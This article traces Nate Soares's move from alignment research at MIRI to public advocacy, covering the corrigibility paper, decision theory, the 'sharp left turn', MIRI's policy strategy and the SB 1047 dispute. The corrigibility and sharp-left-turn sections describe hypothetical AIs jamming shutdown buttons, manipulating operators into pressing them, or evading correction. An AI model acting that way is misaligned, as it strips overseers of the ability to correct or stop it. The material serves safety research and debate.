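# Nate Soares's move from directing research at MIRI to public advocacy, 2023–2025

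## Soares's research years at MIRI and why he lost hope in the research, 2014–2022

Nate Soares is an AI safety researcher who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, from 2015 to 2023. MIRI's concern is that AI systems smarter than any human could pursue goals their makers never intended and kill everyone in the process. For most of his time in charge, Soares treated this as a scientific problem that a small group of mathematicians and engineers had some chance of solving. In 2023 he became MIRI's president and turned to persuading officials and the public that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at every mental task, has to stop. He made that case most visibly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2025.

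MIRI had changed course before Soares joined. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the group turned to what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2012. In 2013, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it cut back on public outreach in favour of mathematical research. Soares left Google to join in 2014 and succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as executive director in June 2015.

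### The plan in 2015

Within two weeks of taking over, Soares answered questions from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He had a research team of three, with a fourth due in August, and he wanted to hire, publish more and engage more with academic computer scientists. Over the next five years, he hoped to develop a theory of how to build a safe general intelligence given unlimited computing power, though he called five years "wildly optimistic" for the full theory. Even with unlimited computing power, he said, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible.

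When asked how this research could help if mainstream AI went another way, Soares said he saw only two kinds of path to a good outcome: building an aligned AI from scratch that was powerful enough to prevent dangerous ones, or coordinating globally on a very large scale so that the world could take its time. He thought both looked hard, but the technical path looked "slightly more promising". He also thought that humans have a better record of producing new mathematics than of deliberately steering societies. His later turn to advocacy reversed a fairly close judgment, since he already supported any attempt to make the political path more viable.

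### Corrigibility

MIRI called its mathematical work agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and accept correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues addressed correction in *Corrigibility*, a January 2015 workshop paper that calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to repair it or switch it off.

The usual model of a rational agent is not corrigible. Such an agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and it takes whichever action has the highest expected score. If the score counts diamonds, the agent has a reason to resist being switched off or rewritten to value something else, because it would then make fewer diamonds. Understanding that the programmers meant something different does not change this, because its utility function still counts only diamonds. Penalties for deception do not remove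 the incentive either, since they give the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition of deception does not cover.

The paper reduces the problem to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, N, which may contain mistakes, and another, S, which rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when they press the button, neither prevents nor causes a press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work.

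The obvious way to make an agent accept a shutdown button is to score it on its normal work if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance of a press is one half. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7 points on average. If jamming the button loses the agent 1 point but guarantees it the 10 for normal work, jamming is worth 9, so the agent jams it. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent does best by getting itself switched off, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to frighten the programmers into pressing the button.

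Making the two payoffs equal at the start is not enough, because an agent's prospects change. One that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose from being off. The authors therefore tried a version of "utility indifference", a technique due to their co-author Stuart Armstrong, which restores the balance for every first action *a*. When someone presses the button, the agent gets S plus a correction:

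f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here E stands for expected value. Whatever the agent does first, it now expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when told to, and that it will not accept even a tiny loss merely to change the odds of a press.

The same proof shows that, before the button is pressed, the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press it. If it is writing software for heavy machinery, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command. It also has a reason to "manage the news" by having the button pressed when the outcome is bad. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points on heads and nothing on tails, so that just watching it is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The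 agent counts only the cases without a press, so it values the toss at 10 and builds the arm.

The authors thought a different treatment of "what would happen if" might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed worse to them because it follows from the balancing itself. They left the whole question "wide-open", and philosophers have continued to work on it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends AIs that seek their own shutdown against the 2015 objection that they would manipulate people into switching them off.

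### Deciding against a copy of oneself

MIRI's decision theory also centers on the question "What would happen if?" *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) opens with an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

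Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent considers only what her act causes. Her choice cannot affect the twin in the other room, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever the twin does, so she defects. The twin reasons the same way, and both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that she instead ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. The twin runs the same procedure, so the procedure's output determines both choices, and she cooperates.

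Formally, both theories take a graph of what depends on what, change one node, and work out the consequences. Causal theory changes the node for the physical act, while functional theory changes the node for the output of the decision procedure, which also changes the twin's choice. Many philosophers still hold that defecting is the rational choice.

Anybody who has a program's source code can predict what it will do. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has read the code of a wealthy trading agent. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory pays once the virus is out, because it would otherwise lose $150 million. The researcher can predict this and so releases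 the virus. If the agent would predictably refuse to pay, the researcher would not release it.

The authors argue that a causal agent could only partly solve this problem by rewriting itself to refuse. It would protect itself against people who obtain its code later, but not against someone who already has a copy of the original, because by causal reasoning nothing it does now can affect what that copy does.

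MIRI had a rule that does better in such cases, provided that somebody supplies the graph, but nobody knew how to construct it. The graph has to represent what else would be different if a piece of mathematics had come out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares call working that out from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" in their theory.

### The 2017 programme and the verdict of 2020

In *2018 Update*, a post he signed and MIRI staff helped write, Soares (2018) calls the purpose of such papers "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where one can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He did not think the papers had to be useful to engineers. His example is logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. He counted it as progress because no one at MIRI could have written down any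 such theory a few years earlier.

The post also describes a programme MIRI had begun in 2017, which pursued the same end by writing software. Today's neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to improve its answers. Soares expected systems built this way to remain too opaque to align. MIRI wanted an equally general replacement that people could understand from the start, though it did not try to match gradient descent for speed or convenience. Staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Good engineers could contribute to the programme, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the work "to die soon".

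Almost none of this research was public, because MIRI had decided to keep most results internal by default. This was partly because an insight into alignable AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and partly because researchers reported thinking more freely in private. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get scientific criticism from outside. He also decided that MIRI should not spend its time on persuasion, since many others were already doing that and MIRI's advantage was in research.

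Two years later, the programme was no longer MIRI's main effort. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares saying that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. He did not know whether the cause was how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. It failed partly because alignment research has a deadline and they were moving too slowly to meet it. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, so a lack of money does not explain the decision.

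This verdict covered only the private work begun in 2017. Agent foundations carried on, and the same update recommends new public work by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy. Soares still had some hope for the theory behind the failed project. He and Yudkowsky are almost the only sources on what failed. The work was secret, so outsiders have nothing to examine and can't tell which of his three explanations is right. MIRI's leaders remained as pessimistic about other people's approaches as they had been before the failure.

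### The "sharp left turn"

Soares explained that wider pessimism in 2022. He was troubled that almost nobody was working on the hard part of alignment. He considered alignment itself a normal scientific problem, of a kind that humanity has solved many times. People often assumed that he thought it extraordinarily hard, which he called "flatly false" in *A central AI alignment problem*.

Soares thought the hard part was that an AI system's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only to pass on their genes, and gave them hunger and sexual desire as means to that end. Humans eventually became intelligent enough to understand this, but they did not adopt passing on their genes as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

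Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions, lets operators remove it from a game and answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. The AI then becomes able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, a change Soares calls the "sharp left turn". He argues that its skills carry over because accurate thinking is much the same everywhere, so many kinds of training push toward it. Nothing comparable pushes the AI toward its makers' goals, and a capable AI with almost any other goal has reason to avoid shutdown. In a follow-up post, Soares reviewed a range of current research proposals to argue that the field was neglecting this problem.

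The argument relies heavily on one historical case, and at the crucial point Soares says he is summarising his view instead of arguing for it. It is also hard to test, because he said in advance that good behaviour by systems before the turn would not reassure him. He conceded that sceptics would therefore probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without such a turn might too.

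One long reply, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, replaces the evolution analogy with one its author considers better, and sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. People expect an AI's good behaviour to keep up with its capabilities if they picture humans watching and correcting it as it learns, but not if they picture it learning on its own. The author is still mostly pessimistic, and disagrees more with Soares's reasoning than with his conclusion.

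### The last research team

Soares made one more attempt in September 2022, when he began loosely mentoring a small group of researchers. The group started with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa, and three more people joined later. Kwa described the year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (October 2023), a dialogue with Bird Concept and Raemon, two members of the forum LessWrong.

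The group first aimed to characterise the sharp left turn, but later searched for basic insights into idealised goal-directed thinking. They looked for two conflicting intuitions, one suggesting that something is possible and the other that it is not, then worked through concrete cases and attempted proofs until they resolved the conflict. Soares met the group for about four hours a day, one week in every six. They usually found a problem intractable or irrelevant and dropped it within days or months.

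Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the output and said the year had produced no impressive research. He blamed a shortage of concrete problems, the team's inexperience, difficulty communicating with Soares, and long gaps between meetings. Secrecy hurt this project too. Soares kept most of his detailed models to himself because they were close to insights that could make AI more capable, so the junior researchers had to start more or less from nothing. Kwa did get better at thinking concretely about cognition, and he doubted the group would have done better without Soares.

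His account also bears on the 2022 argument. He said he had joined partly because the rest of the field might be overlooking dangers that Soares understood, including the sharp left turn, but that ARC, another alignment research group, turned out to be thinking about them already.

How much a year like this proves is debatable. One commenter on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* disagreed with many of Kwa's claims and defended investment in early-stage deconfusion. Another reader, commenting on MIRI's 2024 strategy update, made the related point that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that this is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless.

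## What changed in 2023: his role, MIRI's strategy and the meetings in Washington

Soares stepped down as head of MIRI while his last research group was still working. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, took over on a trial basis in February 2023, and MIRI made the change official in June. MIRI (2023) announced it in October, with Bourgon as chief executive and Soares as president. Soares kept his seat on the board, and Yudkowsky became its chair. According to the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa went part-time in March but stayed in the research group until September.

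Soares called the handover largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had run MIRI day to day for many years. He said morale had been low and that he, at least, hadn't seen "many hopeful paths before us". This had changed somewhat over the previous year or so, he said, as growing awareness of AI opened up "new social and political possibilities", and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use many of them. Bourgon thought himself better suited to managing people and hoped to lift morale.

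Nothing in this explanation suggests that Soares gave up the top job in order to campaign. He expected somebody else to make more of the political openings. The trial of a new leader also began before most of the events that MIRI later gave as reasons for its new strategy. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky. In May, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk. These events can at most have helped to make the change permanent, although ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could have influenced the decision to try a new leader.

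Soares also kept some say over research. He, Yudkowsky and Bourgon disagreed about which technical directions were most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund work he believed in.

### Meetings with staffers and elected officials

Soares began meeting congressional staffers in the summer of 2023. He has written that the staffers' response was a big part of why he told Yudkowsky the world was ready for a book, which the two started in early 2024. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, he adds that he has spoken to various elected officials since mid-2023, and increasingly often. These meetings help explain the book, but they began too late to explain his new title.

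Such meetings were still unusual. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, another advocate recalls asking people in AI governance for advice and finding that the vast majority had never talked to a staffer.

The conversation that Soares describes in most detail took place over dinner with an elected official. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he says he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself until it became superintelligent and wiped out humanity, and he thought the process could start in as little as three years. In the online supplement's version, the guests bring up terrorists, but the official's answer is nearly the same.

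The dinner took place in late 2024, when Soares and Yudkowsky were already writing the book, so it can't have helped persuade him that the time was right. The 2023 meetings could have, but he has said little about them except that the message was working.

In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Soares said that some officials who understood the race to superintelligence were "pretty spooked", but that many of them felt unable to say so in public. He thought there was little appetite for a halt so far, mostly because people in the policy world hadn't noticed the problem.

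Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Soares names none of the officials and says he is not at liberty to share all the details. Politicians who agree to dinner with someone from MIRI are probably more interested in the subject than most, and some people have told Soares that these officials were just saying what they thought their supporters wanted to hear. His account is decent evidence that a few officials were privately worried, but much weaker evidence about Congress as a whole or about what those officials would vote for.

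The meetings may also have been a small part of Soares's work at first. When a reader asked about policy in October 2023, Gretta Duleba, MIRI's new communications manager, named Bourgon and Yudkowsky, but not Soares, as the people who spent some of their time on it.

### The strategy of January 2024

Bourgon set out MIRI's new strategy in January 2024. Its main aim was to raise the chance that major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until scientists understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless people. MIRI would also explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support that policy, and keep funding a range of research as a lower priority. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a halt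 later.

In 2015 Soares had thought the technical path looked slightly more promising than global coordination. MIRI now took the opposite view. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

MIRI lost hope in alignment research before it found an alternative. It began to scale back its own research programme in late 2020 and 2021, after Soares concluded that the main project had largely failed. GPT-4 and the model before it then impressed some staff more than they had expected. They took this to mean that AI capable of destroying the world might need few or no new algorithms, which would leave less time for alignment research to succeed.

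In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when human-level AI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. The majority expected it in under ten years, but one researcher answered 52, which pulled up the mean.

The new hope came from the public. In his *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. The article was the magazine's most viewed page for a week and, according to Harlan Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, prompted concerned questions at a White House press briefing. Duleba wrote that MIRI had been used to people in the technology industry dismissing its arguments, and had wrongly expected everyone else to do the same. She had also heard that staff had long avoided the subject in public because they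 thought talk of how powerful AI could get would only make others build it faster.

Page views measure attention rather than agreement, and some of the attention was hostile because Yudkowsky had written that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Duleba, who helped edit the article before she joined MIRI, later called that wording a mistake because nobody at MIRI had anticipated how people would take it.

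The May 2023 statement was better evidence that concern about the risk had become respectable. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for a halt, and those three companies went on building more powerful systems.

MIRI's last example was a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023, where Bourgon was one of sixteen invited guests. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would never have predicted this at the start of the year. The forum was encouraging, but it cannot have been a cause of MIRI's change of focus, which MIRI had announced two months earlier.

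In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) told the senators that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. Many of his requests were more modest than those in the *TIME* article. He asked for a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development, and a registry of the location, owner and use of advanced AI chips. He focused on chips because they are hard to obtain and developers can't easily build the best systems without them.

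He also proposed an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips from countries outside the coalition. Congress could support an alliance to confine the most powerful hardware to a few monitored sites, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

### Why Soares wanted smarter humans first

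Soares went further than MIRI's official position. He and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by "uploading" (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and then leave alignment to those smarter people.

This seems to conflict with his 2022 claim that alignment was a normal scientific problem. He explained, and repeated in the Carnegie interview, that scientists usually get things wrong the first few times. Marie Curie died of a cancer that her work with radiation may have caused. He thought humanity could solve alignment if it had three retries, but that a failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. A problem of ordinary difficulty can therefore be too hard for the people who have to solve it now.

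He also thought regulators would struggle to judge when it had become safe to resume work on AI, whereas success in enhancing humans would be much easier to recognise and the risks would be far lower.

Readers of the strategy update disagreed about how long this would take. One thought that selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades or generations, and that gene editing and brain uploading were not feasible within the next few decades. Others argued that gene editing could work much sooner. If the more pessimistic view is right, Soares's plan requires a halt of a generation or more, which would be hard to get from governments that had not yet agreed to a short one.

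### Objections to the new strategy

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired in 2023 to manage its research, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She agreed that policy and communications work could help in the short term, but thought MIRI had more to offer through research over a longer period. She wanted more experiments and more work on questions regulators would soon face, such as how to base safety standards on things they could measure. She thought there were fewer technical arguments aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected persuading the companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

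MIRI followed part of this advice. By April 2024 it was launching a team to do technical research for regulators, with Thiergart as one of its first two members. Public communication and policy change remained its top priority, however.

The reader of the update who thought too few people had tried original approaches also argued that researchers might solve alignment within ten years, and perhaps much sooner. The reader gave the example of late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken belief in absolute rest, until Einstein published special relativity. The reader therefore wanted more people to develop their own approaches, and worried about the growing push toward policy work.

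One reply praised the comment and agreed with most of it. The physics example shows that slow progress is a poor guide to how long a problem will take. That makes success within ten years possible, but not necessarily likely, and the median MIRI researcher expected human-level AI in nine years. Even someone who was persuaded by the reader would have good reason to want more time.

Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, worried about its credibility if it put all its effort into telling people that alignment is hard and alignment then seemed to make progress. Whether that progress was real or an illusion that most people couldn't detect, MIRI and its allies could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings, and everyone else calling for a pause might suffer by association. Dai thought the danger from AI easily justified a pause,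 but he complained that MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was probably now overconfident about how hard it was.

Another reader answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it turned out to be wrong about alignment, people *should* trust it less on other subjects. A MIRI staff member agreed, and added that MIRI also relied on points officials could check more easily, such as the lack of consensus on how to solve the problem. Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had not flatly called alignment extremely difficult, so a breakthrough might surprise him less.

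The same person admitted that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that alignment would not be solved in time. This concedes a good deal to Dai. MIRI could defend its honesty whatever happened, but its case for a halt depended on a forecast about alignment research, which it had largely stopped doing.

### What happened to the research

Thiergart's new technical governance team started with her and Peter Barnett, who had been in Soares's last research group, and hoped to grow to five to eight people by the end of 2024. It planned to study the weaknesses of AI companies' voluntary safety policies and to advise policymakers. That spring it sent comments to the US standards agency on drafts about managing AI risk, and to four senators on their proposed framework. It also answered the White House budget office's questions about how the government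 should buy AI, according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

In June 2024, following the change in strategy, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways.

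Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and he was out of a job. The decision process had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He planned to keep studying when an AI that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, but to do so more openly. He felt burned out from working in secret and thought the lack of outside feedback slowed research significantly, contrary to what some people at MIRI believed. Kwa had made a similar complaint about Soares's group a year earlier.

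One reader asked why an organization that wanted a pause would drop the people who could use the extra time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed their mind after talking to the team. This reader concluded that the researchers would be better off setting their own agenda and raising their own money than staying somewhere that had no hope for their work.

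MIRI had enough money when it made these choices. In 2024 it expected to spend $5.6 million, near the bottom of its 2019 to 2023 range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million, and to finish the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years (MIRI 2024). It did not know whether donors who had funded alignment research would also fund communications and policy, but enough donors did. MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser was its largest ever, and two later gifts, $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, helped roughly triple its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

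## His argument for speaking bluntly, and how well the evidence supports it

MIRI's new strategy depended on persuading officials, and Soares thought most people who shared his fears were doing this badly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published in June 2025, three months before the book came out, he argued that people who expect AI to kill everyone tend to talk to officials about something milder, such as terrorists using AI. They expect a better reception, but in his experience they often don't get one. He also thinks listeners can tell when someone is holding back and find it suspicious.

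Soares defines courage as saying plainly what you think the main problem is. He suggests doing this politely, for example by telling a senator that they don't have to agree, offering to explain the reasons, and working together in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. But he thinks that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, the listener is more likely to treat the belief as shameful. He therefore advises people to remember that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have voiced the same fear.

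### Naming the danger

In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares wrote that a courageous speaker might say that the race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and that humanity shouldn't be running it, or "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He would even call an AI developer's statement courageous, though perhaps not their behaviour, if they said that the world should ideally shut down every AI company but that they were building superintelligence anyway because they expected to do it better than the next person.

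Soares's examples of cowardly statements include saying that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons, and saying that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is very small. These statements are cowardly only if the speaker is worried about something bigger. A biologist who thinks engineered viruses are the main danger can warn about AI-made bioweapons without hiding anything.

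The dinner in late 2024, where the other guests talked about Iran and the elected official talked about superintelligence, is an example of the mistake he means. The guests told him afterwards that the official's answer had surprised them. He says they have spoken much more frankly at later meetings, and that this seemed to work well.

Soares thinks the milder message does harm even when officials like it. In his view, it takes time away from the real problem, confuses people who are trying to understand the situation, and can make enemies of people who would agree about extinction but dislike the smaller measures. An advocate who spends a year talking to an official about bioweapons may exasperate them by coming back the next year to say that everyone is going to die.

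Soares suspects that many advocates would feel awkward saying something so far from what most people think, and mistake that discomfort for evidence that audiences would react badly. He also says that advocates who try the blunt message while signalling that it is weird and shameful haven't tested it fairly. That is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because he can always blame a failure on the delivery.

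Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued with Soares at length in the comments. Shlegeris agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of their views, but he objected to Soares's advice to present them as obvious, because a listener who doesn't find them obvious may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks the listener is an idiot. Shlegeris prefers to state his concerns plainly while acknowledging that they might not be obvious. He also finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take our stuff.

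Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to condescend or feign certainty. He thought people in AI safety spend so much time arguing about whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they sound unsure when an official asks, even though they are quite confident that the race is reckless. Shlegeris said he knew nobody who spoke timidly to officials for that reason. Soares said that in the meetings he had attended, most people held back in some way. Neither man could show the other his conversations, so they didn't resolve the disagreement.

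Another commenter gave a more principled reason for hedging. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may think a campaign to stop AI could easily make things worse, much as Iranian leftists who campaigned against the Shah had little say in what replaced him. Such a person can't honestly tell an official only that the race should stop. By Soares's own definition, the courageous thing is to give the complicated answer.

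### The dispute over SB 1047

Soares's main example of a cowardly strategy is SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Soares had advised friends who helped draft it to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for rules strong enough to prevent it. He writes that the first drafts had "the faintest of teeth" and that the legislature soon removed them.

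He describes the result as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which understates what the bill required. Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that developers would have had to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, with a new state board to oversee them. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that developers would also have needed to be able to switch off models under their direct control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is closer to Soares's view, writing in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

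One of the drafters told Soares that the veto proved his advice dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if they had watered it down a little more. Soares thought the bill had failed to get its message across. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance had warned that it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. To Soares, these warnings showed that politicians saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He asked why anyone who really believed that everybody was going to die would respond by asking for annual reports.

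Cruz and Vance had no vote on a California bill, so their remarks are weak evidence about why it failed. Newsom's stated reasons don't fit either account very well. He complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and imposed "stringent standards" on even the most basic functions of a large one. A bill aimed at preventing extinction would also have singled out the most powerful models, so it would have drawn the same objection about size. A weaker bill might have satisfied him about stringency, but the objection about size would have remained. His public reasons may not have been the real ones. Shlegeris thought that the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill had probably persuaded him.

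Shlegeris also asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill that openly addressed a looming danger described by scientists and industry leaders, with rules that fitted that danger, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He had no strong view on whether such a bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be *less* likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that this could be hindsight.

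This concession makes the disagreement about the veto much smaller. Soares and his friend may both have expected a blunter bill to fail. They disagree about whether an honest bill that failed would have been more useful than a modest bill with a real chance of passing. Soares thinks SB 1047 had a neutral to quite bad effect on the conversation, because it implied that annual reports could more or less deal with the problem. Shlegeris thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover if enacted, even though it fell well short of what was needed.

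Soares concedes in the essay that he and his friend each interpreted the veto to fit what they already believed, so they couldn't use it to decide who was right. The same thing happened when an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was set on a suicidal race, while Soares was encouraged that Vance was thinking about the right problem.

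### The book and its endorsements

By the time Soares published the essay, he and Yudkowsky had already written a book that followed its advice, encouraged by Soares's private meetings in Washington. He hoped that a clear and successful book, with a media tour, would bring the conversation into the mainstream. He then used the early praise for the book as his main evidence that speaking bluntly works.

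He found the response from national security professionals especially striking. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time, which may have been a polite refusal.

They also did well with people they could reach through a loose personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Most of these people offered a solid endorsement. Soares couldn't remember any of these attempts failing, but he thought a few probably had, since the table they kept to track them "quickly devolved into chaos".

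Elsewhere they did worse. Few of the famous people they cold-emailed, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, replied. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had yet been willing to do so in public.

The endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* vary in how far they support the claim in its title. On the book's website, Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, calls it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to "global human annihilation". Yudkowsky and Soares also published praise from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who calls the risks very real and says that both sceptics and believers need to understand the argument. A person could agree with Schneier and still think the title is false.

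People who endorse a book are a selected sample. If only one reader in five finds it convincing, and only those readers send in a quotation for the cover, every quotation will still be favorable. The refusals therefore matter, and the seven national security professionals are better evidence than the rest because Soares reports how many he asked. But seven is a small number, and he doesn't explain how he chose them. The moderator who picked *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* for LessWrong's readers liked its message but found the argument only moderately convincing, for much the same reason.

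One commenter, apparently from the book's own team, told another reader that the endorsements would have been surprising even if the team had cherry-picked them as hard as it could, because "You usually just can't find cherries like those." This is a fair point about what respectable people are now willing to say. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* similarly reports that its author had expected far fewer people to publicly back a book with such a blunt title.

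Soares's friend from SB 1047 was also impressed, saying the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in public debate without being dismissed. But the friend wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, because what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Another reader, who had worked on a report mostly written in 2023, remembered fierce resistance behind the scenes to words like "extinction". This reader agreed with the friend about 2023 and with Soares about 2025.

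The endorsements also can't show that bluntness works *better*, because Soares and Yudkowsky didn't send the same people a milder book. And a retired official risks much less by praising a book than a serving politician would by supporting a halt.

### What other advocates found

Akash Wasil, who was working on AI policy at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. He had half expected them to laugh at the idea of AI causing extinction as science fiction. He recalls in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that many could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and some were already worried about something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

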